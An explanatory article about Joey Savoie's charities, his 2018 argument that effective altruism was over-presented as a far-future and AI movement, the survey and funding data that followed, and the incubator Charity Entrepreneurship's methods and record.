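# Joey Savoie on effective altruism's shift toward longtermism and AI

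## Effective altruism and Savoie's first charities, up to 2018

Effective altruism is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Its members give money, choose careers and start organisations based on where they think their money and time will help most. Joey Savoie has worked in the movement since 2013. He co-founded two charities, Charity Science and Charity Science Health, and then Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found more. Since 2018 he has argued that effective altruism presents itself too much as a movement about the far future and artificial intelligence.

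Savoie said in Clearer Thinking's 2023 podcast interview *Should you become a charity entrepreneur?* that almost everyone would accept the one-sentence definition of effective altruism. He thinks the movement is distinctive because of the assumptions that come with that definition, about ethics and how to handle evidence. He also thinks effective altruism is closer to a question than an answer. Effective altruists could in principle change their minds about which problem matters most and stay in the movement, whereas a communist who decides that the libertarians are right has to leave and join them.

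Effective altruists call such a problem a cause area, meaning a broad field, such as global health, to which people can devote money and work. Three have dominated. The first is global poverty and health, where GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. The second is animal welfare, mostly that of farmed animals. The third is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whether from nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI that escapes human control. Work on poverty and farmed animals is mostly neartermist, meaning that its main benefits go to people or animals alive now or soon. Those benefits are usually measurable.

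To compare things this different, many effective altruists use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme is certain to save 10 lives, and another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The first has an expected value of 10 lives, and the second has 0.01 × 2,000, or 20. By this measure the second programme is twice as good, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

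That way of counting gives longtermism much of its force. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Philosophers including Nick Bostrom, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have worked out careful versions. The basic argument runs:

1. Future people matter. A person's happiness or suffering does not count for less because that person will live in the year 3000.
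2. There may be vast numbers of them. If humanity lasts another million years at something like its present size, the people yet to be born will outnumber the living by more than ten thousand to one.
3. Some things people do now can change the odds that this future happens and goes well, above all by lowering existential risk.
4. So even a small change in those odds has enormous expected value. If a trillion people may live in the future, a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation.

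The result is proportional to the assumed probability. At one in a billion, the same project saves a thousand lives. Savoie, by contrast, began his career with projects whose results he could count within a year.

### Charity Science

Joey Savoie came across effective altruism in his early twenties. In 2013 he and a co-founder paused college in Canada to start Effective Fundraising, an organisation whose sole purpose would be to raise money for charities that evaluators already recommended. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that advised them, reasoned that if a dollar spent on fundraising brings in more than a dollar, a group that fundraises for the best charities does more good per dollar than the charities themselves. The founders planned to spend six months applying for grants for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, and The Humane League, which campaigns for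 farmed animals. Grant writing returned an average of about $8 for every $1, according to surveys.

80,000 Hours thought the founders were committing themselves too early. If only one grant application in twenty succeeds, a beginner has to write many before learning whether he is good at it, and each answer takes six to twelve months. The advisers would have put more weight on experiments and suggested paying an experienced grant writer, but the founders went ahead anyway.

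The advisers were right about the grants. In its one-year review, the project, by then renamed Charity Science, judged the grant writing a failure. The project had raised about 10,000 Canadian dollars in its first six months. In the next six it raised about $46,000, mainly through a sponsored walk and a campaign in which supporters asked for donations for their birthdays. Over the year it raised $55,974 and spent around $15,000, a return of $3.70 for every dollar spent. The team had written down in advance that it would shut down if it raised less than $20,000 and consider expanding if it raised more than $50,000.

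The $3.70 figure does not account for what the founders might have done instead. Their original goal of $50,000 was roughly what they thought they could have donated by earning to give, which means taking ordinary jobs and giving away the surplus. The first year's total, after costs, was below that. The two amounts are about equal if the total includes the $11,750 in donations and matching funds that the team left out because it could not be sure of having caused them.

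The same problem returned on a larger scale after two and a half years. The co-founders' upper estimate of what staff and volunteers could otherwise have contributed was about $500,000, which the team called extremely soft. Including it raised the charity's total cost to about $580,000. Depending on the figures used, the charity had raised between fifty cents and eleven dollars per dollar of cost. The team found it odd to set speculative costs against only the firmest donations, but a critic replied that a sceptic should do exactly that. When Bill Gates volunteers at a soup kitchen, his time costs the kitchen nothing on paper, yet it is the largest cost involved. The critic had the stronger argument about the method, though it produces a worst case rather than a best guess.

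Charity Science then planned experiments with online advertising, niche marketing and a will-writing guide encouraging people to leave money to top charities. By late 2016 it had stopped experimenting. It kept its two most successful methods, legacies and fundraising by supporters among their friends, and its founders had turned their attention to a new charity.

### Charity Science Health

After six months of research into global poverty, Charity Science reported that the strongest idea it had found was to text vaccination reminders to parents in India. Families often intend to have a child vaccinated and then miss the appointment. The new charity, Charity Science Health, began in July 2016 and would run the programme itself, sending two reminders for each scheduled vaccination, one a week ahead and one the day before.

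The evidence for reminders was decent but limited. Charity Entrepreneurship's review found five studies in low- and middle-income countries where reminders raised vaccination coverage by between 8.7 and 17.5 percentage points, and two where they made no difference. India had free vaccines, plenty of mobile phones and several possible partners. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Joey Savoie, July 20, 2016* (2016), the plan was to try about three ways of working through partner organisations, then if necessary three ways of working directly, and to identify the best by July 2017. GiveWell's programme for young charities supplied $200,000 and donors within effective altruism gave another $50,000, which covered the first year.

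Charity Science Health could send text reminders cheaply but struggled to get the right phone numbers. In August 2017, GiveWell (2017) reported that the charity had spent its first year on this problem without settling on a method. It had considered buying lists, placing its own staff in hospitals, partnering with non-profits that already sent reminders, hiring data-collection organisations and persuading state governments to gather the numbers. The delay mattered because the charity wanted to test its reminders in a randomised controlled trial, which would choose at random who received them. The trial needed at least 50,000 numbers to detect a difference of three to five percentage points, and the charity hoped to have 100,000 by July 2018. GiveWell gave $357,543 towards a second year and estimated a 15% chance that the charity would be one of its top charities by the end of 2019.

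In May 2019 GiveWell (2019) decided to end its support for the charity. Only five hospitals had agreed to enrol patients, so the charity had switched to sending surveyors door to door, and GiveWell could not tell which method it would use next or at what cost. There had been no trial of the programme, and GiveWell roughly estimated that it was seven times as cost-effective as handing out cash, moderately below the charities GiveWell was then funding. Savoie and his co-founder, who had been part of the reason for the earlier grants, had also left for Charity Entrepreneurship. GiveWell recommended an exit grant of $214,425 to keep the charity going while it looked for other donors.

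The idea of sending text-message reminders survived when Charity Science Health merged with Suvita, a vaccination charity that came out of Charity Entrepreneurship's 2019 programme. The grant described in GiveWell's *Suvita* (2023) was large enough to roughly triple Suvita's annual budget. The evidence has also grown, and GiveWell's *Short Message Service (SMS) Reminders to Increase Infant Vaccination* now draws on 16 randomised trials. It estimates that reminders cut the number of children who miss their vaccinations by about 15%, though results vary considerably between studies. Where 30 children in 100 go unvaccinated, that would mean four or five more protected, about the size of effect that Charity Science Health's trial would have tested for.

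Later evidence modestly supports the method Savoie chose, but nobody measured whether his own charity raised vaccination rates. He nonetheless describes it as a charity that increased them in *AMA with Ambitious Impact’s Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, a question session on the effective altruism movement's online forum. Asked there what he had got wrong early on, he said that he had overvalued experience in a field and underrated traits such as hard work. He also said that he had concentrated too much on the movement and built too few strong relationships outside it.

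### The salary rule and the veil of ignorance

While running Charity Science Health, Savoie wrote a forum post about how much someone in his position ought to earn. Many effective altruists in effect choose their own income, by taking a low salary at a non-profit or by donating everything above a limit. Savoie and his partner had settled on the world's average GDP per person, then about US$10,000 a year, or $20,000 for the two of them. His monthly budget in Vancouver was $806, including $220 for half of a shared room and $170 for food.

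He gave several reasons for the figure. It is what each person would get if the world shared its income equally, it rises as the world gets richer, and a couple without children could live on it in many rich cities. He did not feel deprived or think it made him work worse. He also thought it fitted the veil of ignorance.

In the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, you choose the rules of a society without knowing who in it you will be. Suppose a world has two people, one earning $50,000 a year and the other $1,000, and you have an even chance of being either. Moving $1,000 from the richer person to the poorer would take 2% of the first person's income and double the second's, so you would want the transfer. Savoie has continued to give this as his reason for donating. In *Share what GWWC and the 10% Pledge has meant to you*, Giving What We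 Can (2024) asked people who had pledged at least a tenth of their income what the pledge meant to them. Savoie wrote that the idea had always motivated him, and that a world in which the richest quarter give significantly to people who are worse off had always "felt right". He told Clearer Thinking that effective altruists often put the idea in terms of consequences, but that it does not depend on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whatever produces the most total well-being.

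The veil is an unreliable way to set a salary, though, because the result depends heavily on who is behind it. One commenter pointed out that an average that included animals would be less than $200 a year, and that the median human income, which is far below the mean, is a better measure of a fair share. An equal split would also leave nothing extra for someone with an expensive illness. Savoie conceded most of this. He said he had first worked out what he could live on without harming his work, and only then noticed that it matched the world average.

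The longer argument in the comments was that thrift wastes time worth more than the money it saves when someone's work is valuable enough. The commenter's example was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, whose every extra hour of work might bring thousands of dollars to good charities. At $1,000 an hour, spending $200,000 a year on a flat near the office, an assistant and taxis would pay for itself if it freed 200 working hours, about four a week. The commenter suspected that Savoie too would do more good on a higher salary, and that many people in the movement undervalued their time to look humble.

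Another commenter doubted the exchange rate between money and time. He argued that few people's hours are worth that much, and that time spent being frugal need not reduce time for work, as it had not in his own case. Savoie replied that he and his staff tracked their hours, and that the location of the office had made almost no difference to them. Hiring a personal assistant had saved him little time, partly because of the coordination involved and partly because banks insist on speaking to the account holder. He already paid for grocery delivery and a monthly cleaner, and he valued his time at what it would cost to hire a replacement, not at what he earned. He wanted to see any data showing that spending more led to more working hours, but nobody in the exchange produced any. Savoie's records came from one small team, so they are some evidence about his own case but very little about Karnofsky's.

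Others worried about the example it set. Savoie was healthy, had no student debt, worked from home and split the rent, and a newcomer without those advantages might conclude that effective altruism was for ascetics. He replied that people set their moral standards by what they see others do, so a movement that promoted only its easy version might give less.

He did not keep up the practice. Asked about it some years later, he said that he had moved to London for work, lived with a partner only some of the time, and could no longer keep to the figure without losing productivity. He was living on £20,000 to £30,000 a year. He did not apply the rule to his employees either. He later gave the average salary at Charity Entrepreneurship as £39,300, about half his figure for the average job in effective altruism and well over three times the world's GDP per person. He still did not think that a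 higher salary would make him much more productive, and he was more worried about the movement's spending than before.

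## The 2018 complaint that the movement was being presented as a far-future and AI movement

By 2018 Savoie thought that newcomers to effective altruism were getting a misleading picture of it. In *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* (2018), a post on the movement's forum, he argued that anything that serves as the public face of effective altruism should match what a broad range of its members think. If a member who loves Fair Trade told people that effective altruism was all about Fair Trade, other members would object, however sure that person was that Fair Trade was the best cause. Savoie saw the same problem in how the movement's main organisations presented the far future and AI.

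### The handbook, the money and the local groups

His most public example was the second edition of the EA Handbook, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) released in May 2018 for people new to the ideas. CEA runs the movement's main conferences and supports its local groups. A commenter whom Savoie quoted counted the pages and found that AI took up 45.7% of the part on causes. More than half of each article on poverty and on animals covered reasons a reader might not choose that cause. Yet only 16% of respondents to the EA Survey, an opt-in poll of the movement, had named AI as their top cause. Among those working full-time at non-profits, 11% had chosen AI and 44% poverty.

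Another commenter responded with a different count, adding up the staff of 17 organisations that had posted updates in the movement's newsletter. About 66% worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22% at ones focused on poverty and 12% at ones focused on animals. Compared with those figures, 45.7% for AI looks reasonable, though he doubted that a handbook should divide its pages this way. The count missed most people who work professionally on poverty, because aid agencies have no reason to send updates to an effective altruism newsletter. It also left out big animal charities such as The Humane League.

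The handbook's editor apologised for not consulting more widely. He said he had included three articles on AI because readers misunderstand it more easily than malaria or factory farming. But he also defended the handbook's emphasis, saying that effective altruism involves hard choices between causes and that CEA's best guess was that people should work on improving the long-term future. CEA changed some of the contents within the month and then postponed a third edition, which eventually appeared.

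Savoie also objected to the claim that effective altruism was not short of money. He thought this was true only of far-future work. People who cared about the far future had less reason to earn to give, but a donor who cared about malaria could hear the general claim and wrongly conclude that donations no longer mattered much.

Savoie had the least evidence for his claims about local groups. He wrote that movement-building organisations tightly controlled this work and used it mainly to produce members focused on the far future and AI. A CEA employee who had helped to start a group in Boston replied that nobody needs permission to start one. The employee could remember only one request to focus on a particular cause, which came from Giving What We Can when it worked only on global poverty. Savoie answered that he was passing on what people closer to the groups had told him. He knew of no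 group that had been stopped from covering another cause, but he had heard that groups with a far-future focus were more likely to get money and attention, which would affect which groups grew.

He did not think everything had shifted towards the far future and AI. Voting on the forum did not consistently favour one cause, the movement's Facebook jobs group advertised posts in all of them, and the Wikipedia article covered all three. *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's popular introduction from 2015, did not favour one cause either. Anyone could contribute to the forum, the jobs group and the Wikipedia article, and the book was three years older than the new handbook. When someone asked which book to recommend, the handbook's editor said *Doing Good Better* was probably the better introduction, but the handbook better reflected which causes to prioritise.

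### Two counts of the same conference

Savoie added up the 2018 talks at EA Global, the movement's main conference, and got 3 hours on global poverty, 4.5 on animal welfare and 11.5 on existential risk, which is about 61% of the total. He counted two hours of talks about animals in the far future under animals. Counting them under the far future instead would raise its share to 71%. The CEA curator in charge of the programme also counted the talks, and put AI and catastrophic risks at 25%.

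| | Savoie: share of hours | Curator: share of all talks | Curator: share of talks on these three causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty and health | 16% | 14% | 23% |
| Animals | 24% | 21% | 35% |
| AI and existential risk | 61% | 25% | 42% |
| Everything else | left out | 39% | left out |

About half of the 36-percentage-point gap between the two figures comes from counting different talks. The curator's 25% is a share of all talks, including those on rationality, government and effective altruism itself, which Savoie had left out. Among talks on the three main causes, existential risk's share was 42% (25 out of every 60), which is 17 points higher.

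The other 19 points come from counting hours instead of talks, and from disagreements over what a talk was about. Length alone would explain the 19 points only if talks on existential risk were on average more than twice as long as the others. That seems unlikely, so the two probably sorted some talks differently, as the curator suspected. For example, counting all the talks on government and policy as existential risk would raise its share from 42% to 48%.

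On either count, global poverty got the least time of the three causes, although more people in the 2017 EA Survey had named it as their top cause than had named AI and all other far-future work combined. This mismatch is better evidence for Savoie's complaint than the 61%, because it holds on both counts. But the curator's figures do not support Savoie's claim that the tilt was growing. Existential risk had 41% of the talks on the three main causes across the four conferences of 2017 and 2018, almost the same share as in 2018 alone.

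Savoie also worried that people who cared about poverty would stop attending EA Global. He went to only every second conference, and many of the people he regarded as leaders in poverty work did not go at all. Each absence made the conference less useful to others who cared about poverty, so more of them would stay away. After a few years, a survey of the remaining attendees would seem to show that effective altruists favoured the far future.

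The effect can be large even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 people who favour poverty and 50 who favour the far future attend at first, and each year a fifth of the poverty group stops coming. After three years about 26 of them remain, and in a survey, 66% of attendees would support the far future.

### Remedies and replies

Savoie offered three remedies and admitted that each had costs:

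- Let anyone publish an effective altruism handbook, including one about a single cause. This is easy, and the versions that members like best would spread. But someone could use the name for almost anything, Fair Trade included, and put newcomers off.
- Set a high bar. Anything that claims to represent the movement would give at least 20% of its space to each of existential risk, animals and poverty, and would not favour one organisation or approach. This makes the movement harder to capture, but the right shares are hard to work out and would change whenever a new cause came along.
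- Ask the organisations that build the movement to be indifferent between causes, for instance by consulting others before they publish a handbook or hold a conference. This would leave members more open to a better cause that nobody has found yet. But many of the established organisations already favoured a cause, and nobody could force them to comply.

Whether the 2018 conference would have met the 20% rule depends on which talks are counted. By the curator's figures it would have failed, because global health had only 14% of all talks. If only talks on the three main causes count, it would have passed with 23%. The rule would also stop working with a sixth cause, since five causes at 20% each already fill the programme.

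CEA replied that August in *CEA on community building, representativeness, and the EA Summit*, where Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe (2018) argued that effective altruists should be cause-impartial but not cause-agnostic. They should start without a favourite, compare the causes fairly and then act on the result. On this view, a movement devoted to finding the best causes has no duty to mirror its members' current opinions. The commenter who had counted staff said more bluntly that the most involved members leaned towards the far future because the arguments for it were better.

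Vaughan added in the comments that some ways of making the movement more representative could entrench the existing causes and make it harder for people to change their minds. It was also unclear whom CEA should represent. Representing everyone who identified as an effective altruist might require covering problems that experts thought unimportant, while representing only the leaders might mean ignoring what most members cared about.

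This is a good argument against quotas, but it only partly answers Savoie. An organisation can decide AI matters most and still publish that view under its own name. One critic of the handbook wanted to call it "CEA's Guide to Effective Altruism" for this reason. CEA accepted much of the point. It said resources for the whole movement, such as the forum and EA Global, should mostly describe what members were doing, while some of its other work could promote the causes it thought best.

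Commenters on Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe liked the policy more than how it was carried out. One said that staff at the London group had worried they would need a stronger far-future focus to get CEA's money. The same commenter quoted a statement on CEA's website that, because it thought the long-term future was most of what mattered, it was "more optimistic about others who roughly share this worldview". Another said CEA was so influential that any view it promoted would become the consensus, because people who disagreed would eventually leave.

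A reader of Savoie's post took the argument further, writing that even if 90% of experienced members agreed on a cause, a strong focus on it would make the movement worse at noticing a better one. The reader added that so much agreement might itself be a sign of groupthink. Savoie later made a related case for cause plurality, or backing several top causes at once.

### Whom the leaders represented in 2020

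Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe had left open whom CEA should represent. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, used data to address the question in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (2020). His data included a survey of about 30 people at the Leaders Forum, a meeting for prominent members. One of the people behind *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, the post that published the 2019 results, acknowledged in the comments that the event skewed longtermist.

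On average, the leaders wanted 54% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, 24% to near-term ones and 20% to "meta" work such as research into which causes matter most. Todd compared this with the 2019 EA Survey, in which roughly 450 people gave themselves the highest score for engagement. Of these, 48% chose a longtermist cause as their top cause, 24% a near-term one and 28% meta work. Forum users, whom Savoie had suggested sampling, gave similar answers.

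The gap appeared among less engaged members. Among people with the top two engagement scores, 43% chose longtermist causes and 33% chose near-term ones. Moderately engaged members most often chose global poverty (30%) and climate change (20%). Todd concluded that the leaders represented the most engaged one or two thousand people, and that CEA could reasonably design EA Global around that core.

Todd acknowledged that the two surveys' questions differed, since respondents divided up a budget in one and named a top cause in the other. Savoie's feedback loop is a larger problem for the comparison. The survey's examples of high engagement included working at an effective altruism organisation and attending EA Global. If those places had become uncomfortable for people who cared about poverty, the engaged members' priorities would match the leaders' because those people had left.

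One commenter said they knew many more people who had come to accept longtermism than people who had left over it, but was not sure this was true of the whole movement. David Moss, an analyst of the survey data, added that many members had switched to AI and other longtermist causes. Support for longtermism among forum users had also risen only slightly since 2017, which suggests that there was no mass departure in those years, though people might have left earlier.

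Another commenter wrote that she might have looked like a convert to longtermism, but she was agnostic and had put the community's preferences ahead of her own. She suspected that others felt they had to seem longtermist to keep their access to the community.

### Members, money and 80,000 Hours since 2020

In 2018 one reader of Savoie's post asked when effective altruism would become so focused on the far future that there was no point in taking part. "I give it 2 years," he wrote. This did not happen, at least among members. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of the latest EA Survey, from 2024, reports that about 70% of respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about 70% rated global health and poverty that highly. Animal welfare joined the leading causes for the first time. On average, respondents would give 37% of resources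 to near-term work for people, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term work for animals.

The divide Todd found was still there. Highly engaged respondents would give 39% to longtermist causes and 30% to near-term work for people, while less engaged respondents would give 30% and 46%, respectively.

The organisations have moved further than the members. On 20 March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the careers organisation, which had once advised Savoie, was turning most of its effort to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours said that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, far sooner than most of its staff would have guessed five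 years before. It would keep its old articles online but do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It described this as a cause-impartial decision and recommended other groups, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, to people with other priorities.

This took a large source of careers advice away from people interested in poverty or animals. But 80,000 Hours was open about what it now stood for, unlike the 2018 handbook. CEA has said that promoting the movement's principles will remain its main focus, ahead of work on any particular cause, an approach close to Savoie's third remedy.

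Global health still gets the most money. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated that organisations connected with effective altruism moved about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly half went to global health, 30% to reducing catastrophic risks and 10% to animals. Funding for catastrophic risks rose to around $600 million, from around $240 million in 2024, when it was about 20% of a $1.2 billion total.

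About $500 million of that $600 million came from one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Among all the other organisations, the share going to catastrophic risks fell from about 20% to 10%, partly because GiveWell, which funds only global health, doubled the money it moved. When Moore also excluded GiveWell, the share still fell, from 30% to 20%. Some smaller funders are exceptions, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave 86% of its 2025 grants to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

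AI progress cannot explain the emphasis on AI and the far future that Savoie complained about in 2018. The handbook came out more than four years before ChatGPT, and 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. At the time, people were responding to arguments about what AI might become. Some changed their minds and some probably left, but surveys of those who stayed cannot show how many did each.

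The more recent shift looks different. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, agreement with longtermism and the priority given to biosecurity both fell slightly, and only AI and animal welfare rose in priority. If members who rejected longtermism had simply kept leaving, support for longtermism and for all the far-future causes should have risen together.

Funding followed a similar pattern. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that grants for longtermist work and existential risk fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, while grants for global health fell by 9%. Spending on catastrophic risks jumped in 2025, the year 80,000 Hours changed its strategy because it thought AGI might be close. AI progress is therefore the more likely cause of the recent shift, although people who rate AI highly as a cause still tend to favour longtermist causes in general.

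## Charity Entrepreneurship: starting charities as a career, 2018 to 2026

Savoie left Charity Science Health to help other people start charities. In 2018 he and Karolina Sarek founded Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that selects and pairs founders, gives them a researched idea and training, and helps fund the new charity. A 2017 pilot had already produced Fortify Health, which works with Indian millers to add iron, folic acid and vitamin B12 to wheat flour. By 2024 the organisation had renamed itself Ambitious Impact (AIM) because it now also trained people for other careers, though the incubator kept the old name.

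### How the incubator works

Most founders start with a cause they care about and then decide what to do about it. The incubator starts with the idea and then looks for founders, according to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), an interview with Samantha Kagel, Savoie's successor as chief executive. The steps are:

1. Staff list 200 to 400 ideas in a cause area and spend about six months narrowing them down, studying fewer ideas in more depth each time.
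2. Thousands of people apply. The application consists of small tasks, which also show applicants whether they would enjoy the work. Savoie would rather have an entrepreneur with no research skills than a researcher with no entrepreneurial ones.
3. Participants spend eight weeks trying out ideas and co-founders. They learn to judge evidence on cost-effectiveness, draw up a budget and plan their first year. About a quarter realise that founding a charity does not suit them.
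4. The new teams pitch to a network of donors, and about 85% of participants get money for their first year. The average grant in 2025 was about £100,000.
5. The charity is then fully independent. About a quarter of the new charities have departed from the incubator's initial guidance by the end of the programme, for example by changing how the idea is supposed to work.

Savoie said in his 2025 question session that the choice of co-founders predicts how a charity turns out better than anything else Ambitious Impact (AIM) can track. Kagel now encourages possible partners to disagree early, so that they find out how well they settle a conflict. In the round that starts in February 2027, AIM will also give founders more freedom at the outset by giving them an unsolved problem and three funded months to find a solution.

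Savoie told Clearer Thinking that he preferred starting independent charities to building one large organisation with a department for each idea, which he calls the Oxfam model, because each charity can fail without the others. He also thinks that a charity doing only the best of 25 things will be more cost-effective than one doing all 25. Kagel adds that small organisations move faster, though an established one may be better suited to projects that need a lot of money up front or access to hard-to-reach people.

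Independence weeds out weak charities only if donors look at results. Savoie acknowledged that charities seldom fail outright and that many struggle on with tiny budgets. A charity that is good at fundraising can last for years regardless of what it achieves.

### Pandemics and other causes

The incubator has launched charities for farmed animals, global health, family planning and mental health, and "meta" charities that support other good work. In August 2025 it added climate projects that also help people or animals. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Introducing our newest charity recommendations* (2025) proposed, among other ideas, training brick kiln owners to cut their kilns' emissions. Savoie rotates between causes partly because the tenth-best idea in one may be worse than the best idea in another.

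In 2022 the research team looked at health security, including natural and engineered pandemics. A staff member, weeatquince (2023), described the work in *Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas*. Staff generally thought preventing extinction was worthwhile, but they doubted that anyone could identify the biggest future risks by speculating about technology, or that an organisation would succeed if it could not measure its effects. They therefore looked for projects that would both make a global catastrophe less likely and improve health soon enough to measure. Their models counted lives saved over the next 50 years.

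They recommended two of nearly 200 ideas. One was to campaign for governments to buy new antibiotics by subscription, which would reward companies for developing drugs without encouraging them to sell more. The other was to campaign for academic guidelines on research that could help someone cause a pandemic. weeatquince conceded that neither fully met the goal, because the first was mainly about near-term health and the second mainly about catastrophe.

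Only the first became a charity in the next round. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting* (2023) lists the Alliance for Reducing Microbial Resistance among four new charities, none of which works on research guidelines. weeatquince thought the incubator was unlikely to take on another cause involving existential risk until it had seen how these charities fared. So AIM is mostly neartermist in practice, but it has seriously looked for ways to prevent a global catastrophe.

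### The record and who counted it

Almost all the figures on the incubator's success come from the incubator itself. In April 2023 Savoie said that of every five charities, about two became big successes, two made uncertain progress and one shut down. He counted a charity as a success if it was on track for a charity evaluator's recommendation or if informed people thought it led its field. *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (Zarosa, 2023) gave the same split for the 23 charities launched by then, but used a stricter test, under which the top 40% had to match or beat the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields.

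In September 2025 Savoie estimated that about a third of Charity Entrepreneurship's charities were field leaders, compared with about a tenth of those that other incubators or other people in the movement had started. Kagel said in July 2026 that about 25% of Charity Entrepreneurship's charities closed within two years and that the number could be higher. She thinks the real failures are charities that go on too long with middling results.

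The share could have fallen from 40% to a third because AIM launched charities faster, even if the charities did not get worse. AIM had launched more than 50 by 2025, and Zarosa's count placed every charity in the middle group for its first year, so a faster pace of launches would lower the share of successes for a while.

The comparison with a tenth is harder to interpret because Savoie did not say which charities he was counting. He also said some funders preferred an AIM charity to an identical one from elsewhere, and AIM charities might be "a bit too advantaged" as a result. If leading a field depends partly on impressing funders, some of the gap reflects AIM's reputation.

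Savoie guessed in 2023 that only about two founders in 20 would have started a charity without the programme, which suggests that most of the charities would not otherwise exist. But the other 18 would have done something else with their time, and some of it would have been useful.

As far as Giving What We Can's *AIM* knows, no impact-focused evaluator has directly assessed the incubator. Outsiders have judged some of its charities:

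- Animal Charity Evaluators named the Fish Welfare Initiative a standout charity.
- Founders Pledge, which advises donors, highlighted the cost-effectiveness of Suvita, the vaccination charity that merged with Charity Science Health.
- GiveWell has made large grants to Suvita and to Ansh, which cares for newborns in India.

A third of 50 charities would be about 17, so these cases support the claim that some AIM charities are very good but cannot confirm the one-third rate. Coefficient Giving, which published Kagel's figures, is not neutral either, since it had given AIM nearly $2.4 million by July 2022, according to the forum's entry on AIM.

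AIM says that its charities reach 75 million people and a billion animals, but these figures don't show how many were helped. Family Empowerment Media, for example, broadcasts radio programmes about family planning in Nigeria. Zarosa reported that contraceptive use in Kano state rose by 75% over a period that overlapped with the charity's campaign, but the rise alone doesn't show how much was due to the broadcasts. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project has a clearer record, since it secured its first policy change, in Malawi, after eight months. It now works with governments in more than 40 countries and estimates that it will protect 50 million children.

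### Ansh, from idea to result

Ansh provides kangaroo care, in which a parent holds a premature baby skin-to-skin. Kagel says this cuts deaths by around 30% compared with standard electric incubators. In early 2023 Charity Entrepreneurship was advertising the idea for its summer programme, but a team in the February–March round took it up first. The organisation announced the new charity in *Presenting* that spring.

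Ansh's founders had to work out why existing organisations were not already expanding kangaroo care. They found that training nurses and supplying equipment was more cost-effective than setting up whole wards. Ansh estimates that it saved 150 lives in its first year. By July 2026 it was treating more than 1,600 babies a month, and GiveWell had given it nearly $2 million to expand.

The figure of 150 is the charity's own estimate, and nobody can observe which babies would have died without the care. GiveWell's grant is stronger evidence, because GiveWell could have spent the money elsewhere. *Announcing four new charities!* (Ambitious Impact, December 2025) introduced First Embrace, which will also provide kangaroo care. Ambitious Impact says the method raises an underweight newborn's chance of survival by at least 33%, which probably confuses a fall in deaths with a rise in survival. If 90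 babies in 100 would survive anyway, a 30% cut in deaths saves three more, but a 33% rise in survival would mean about 120 survivors out of 100, which is impossible.

Another charity, the Maternal Health Initiative, collected its own data and then closed. Many studies seemed to support its work with women after childbirth, but they had measured the wrong outcomes, and the idea did not work in practice. Kagel was fairly happy with this failure because the founders learned something and stopped.

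### What a success costs

Savoie told Clearer Thinking that an unsuccessful charity wastes two founders' time for two years and perhaps half a million dollars. To turn this into a rough cost per success, suppose every charity uses that much before anyone can tell whether it will work:

| Share of charities that succeed | Money per success | Founders' time per success |
|---|---|---|
| Two in five (Savoie, 2023) | $1.25 million | 10 years |
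| One in three (Savoie, 2025) | $1.5 million | 12 years |
| One in ten (his figure for other new charities) | $5 million | 40 years |

The money column leaves out the cost of AIM's own staff and research and the value of the founders' time. Savoie said in 2025 that the choice between founding a charity and earning to give becomes unclear for someone who could donate between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. If each year of a founder's time is valued at $200,000, each charity costs another $800,000, and each success costs $3.9 million if one in three charities succeeds. Few founders could donate that much, so this is a cautious estimate.

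GiveWell estimates that mosquito nets save a life for about $5,500, so $3.9 million could save roughly 700 lives. Ansh would need almost five years at its first-year rate to save that many. It would also have to make up for whatever its later donors could have achieved by giving elsewhere. However, Ansh has grown a great deal since its first year.

The sums look much better if the best charities are as good as AIM has suggested. Zarosa and Rensing wrote in *CE Incubation Programs 2024 applications are now open!* (July 2023) that a number of them were potentially 20 to 60 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. But AIM's cost-effectiveness models can contain a lot of guesswork. In the model for the antibiotics campaign, advocacy raised the chance that a US bill would pass from 7.5% to 20%, or in another version from 10% to 17.5%.

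In a comment on weeatquince's post, Ben Stewart said he thought the 7.5-point increase was too high for a new non-profit. He cited one estimate that professional lobbying adds about 2.5 percentage points, and another that was far lower. weeatquince replied that nearly half the road-safety and food-fortification campaigns in AIM's case studies had succeeded, and that the team had scaled those rates down, but admitted that the 7.5-point figure was guesswork. Stewart noted that the campaign still looked cost-effective with a much smaller effect. Even so, picking the best two of nearly 200 ideas tends to favor those with overly optimistic estimates.

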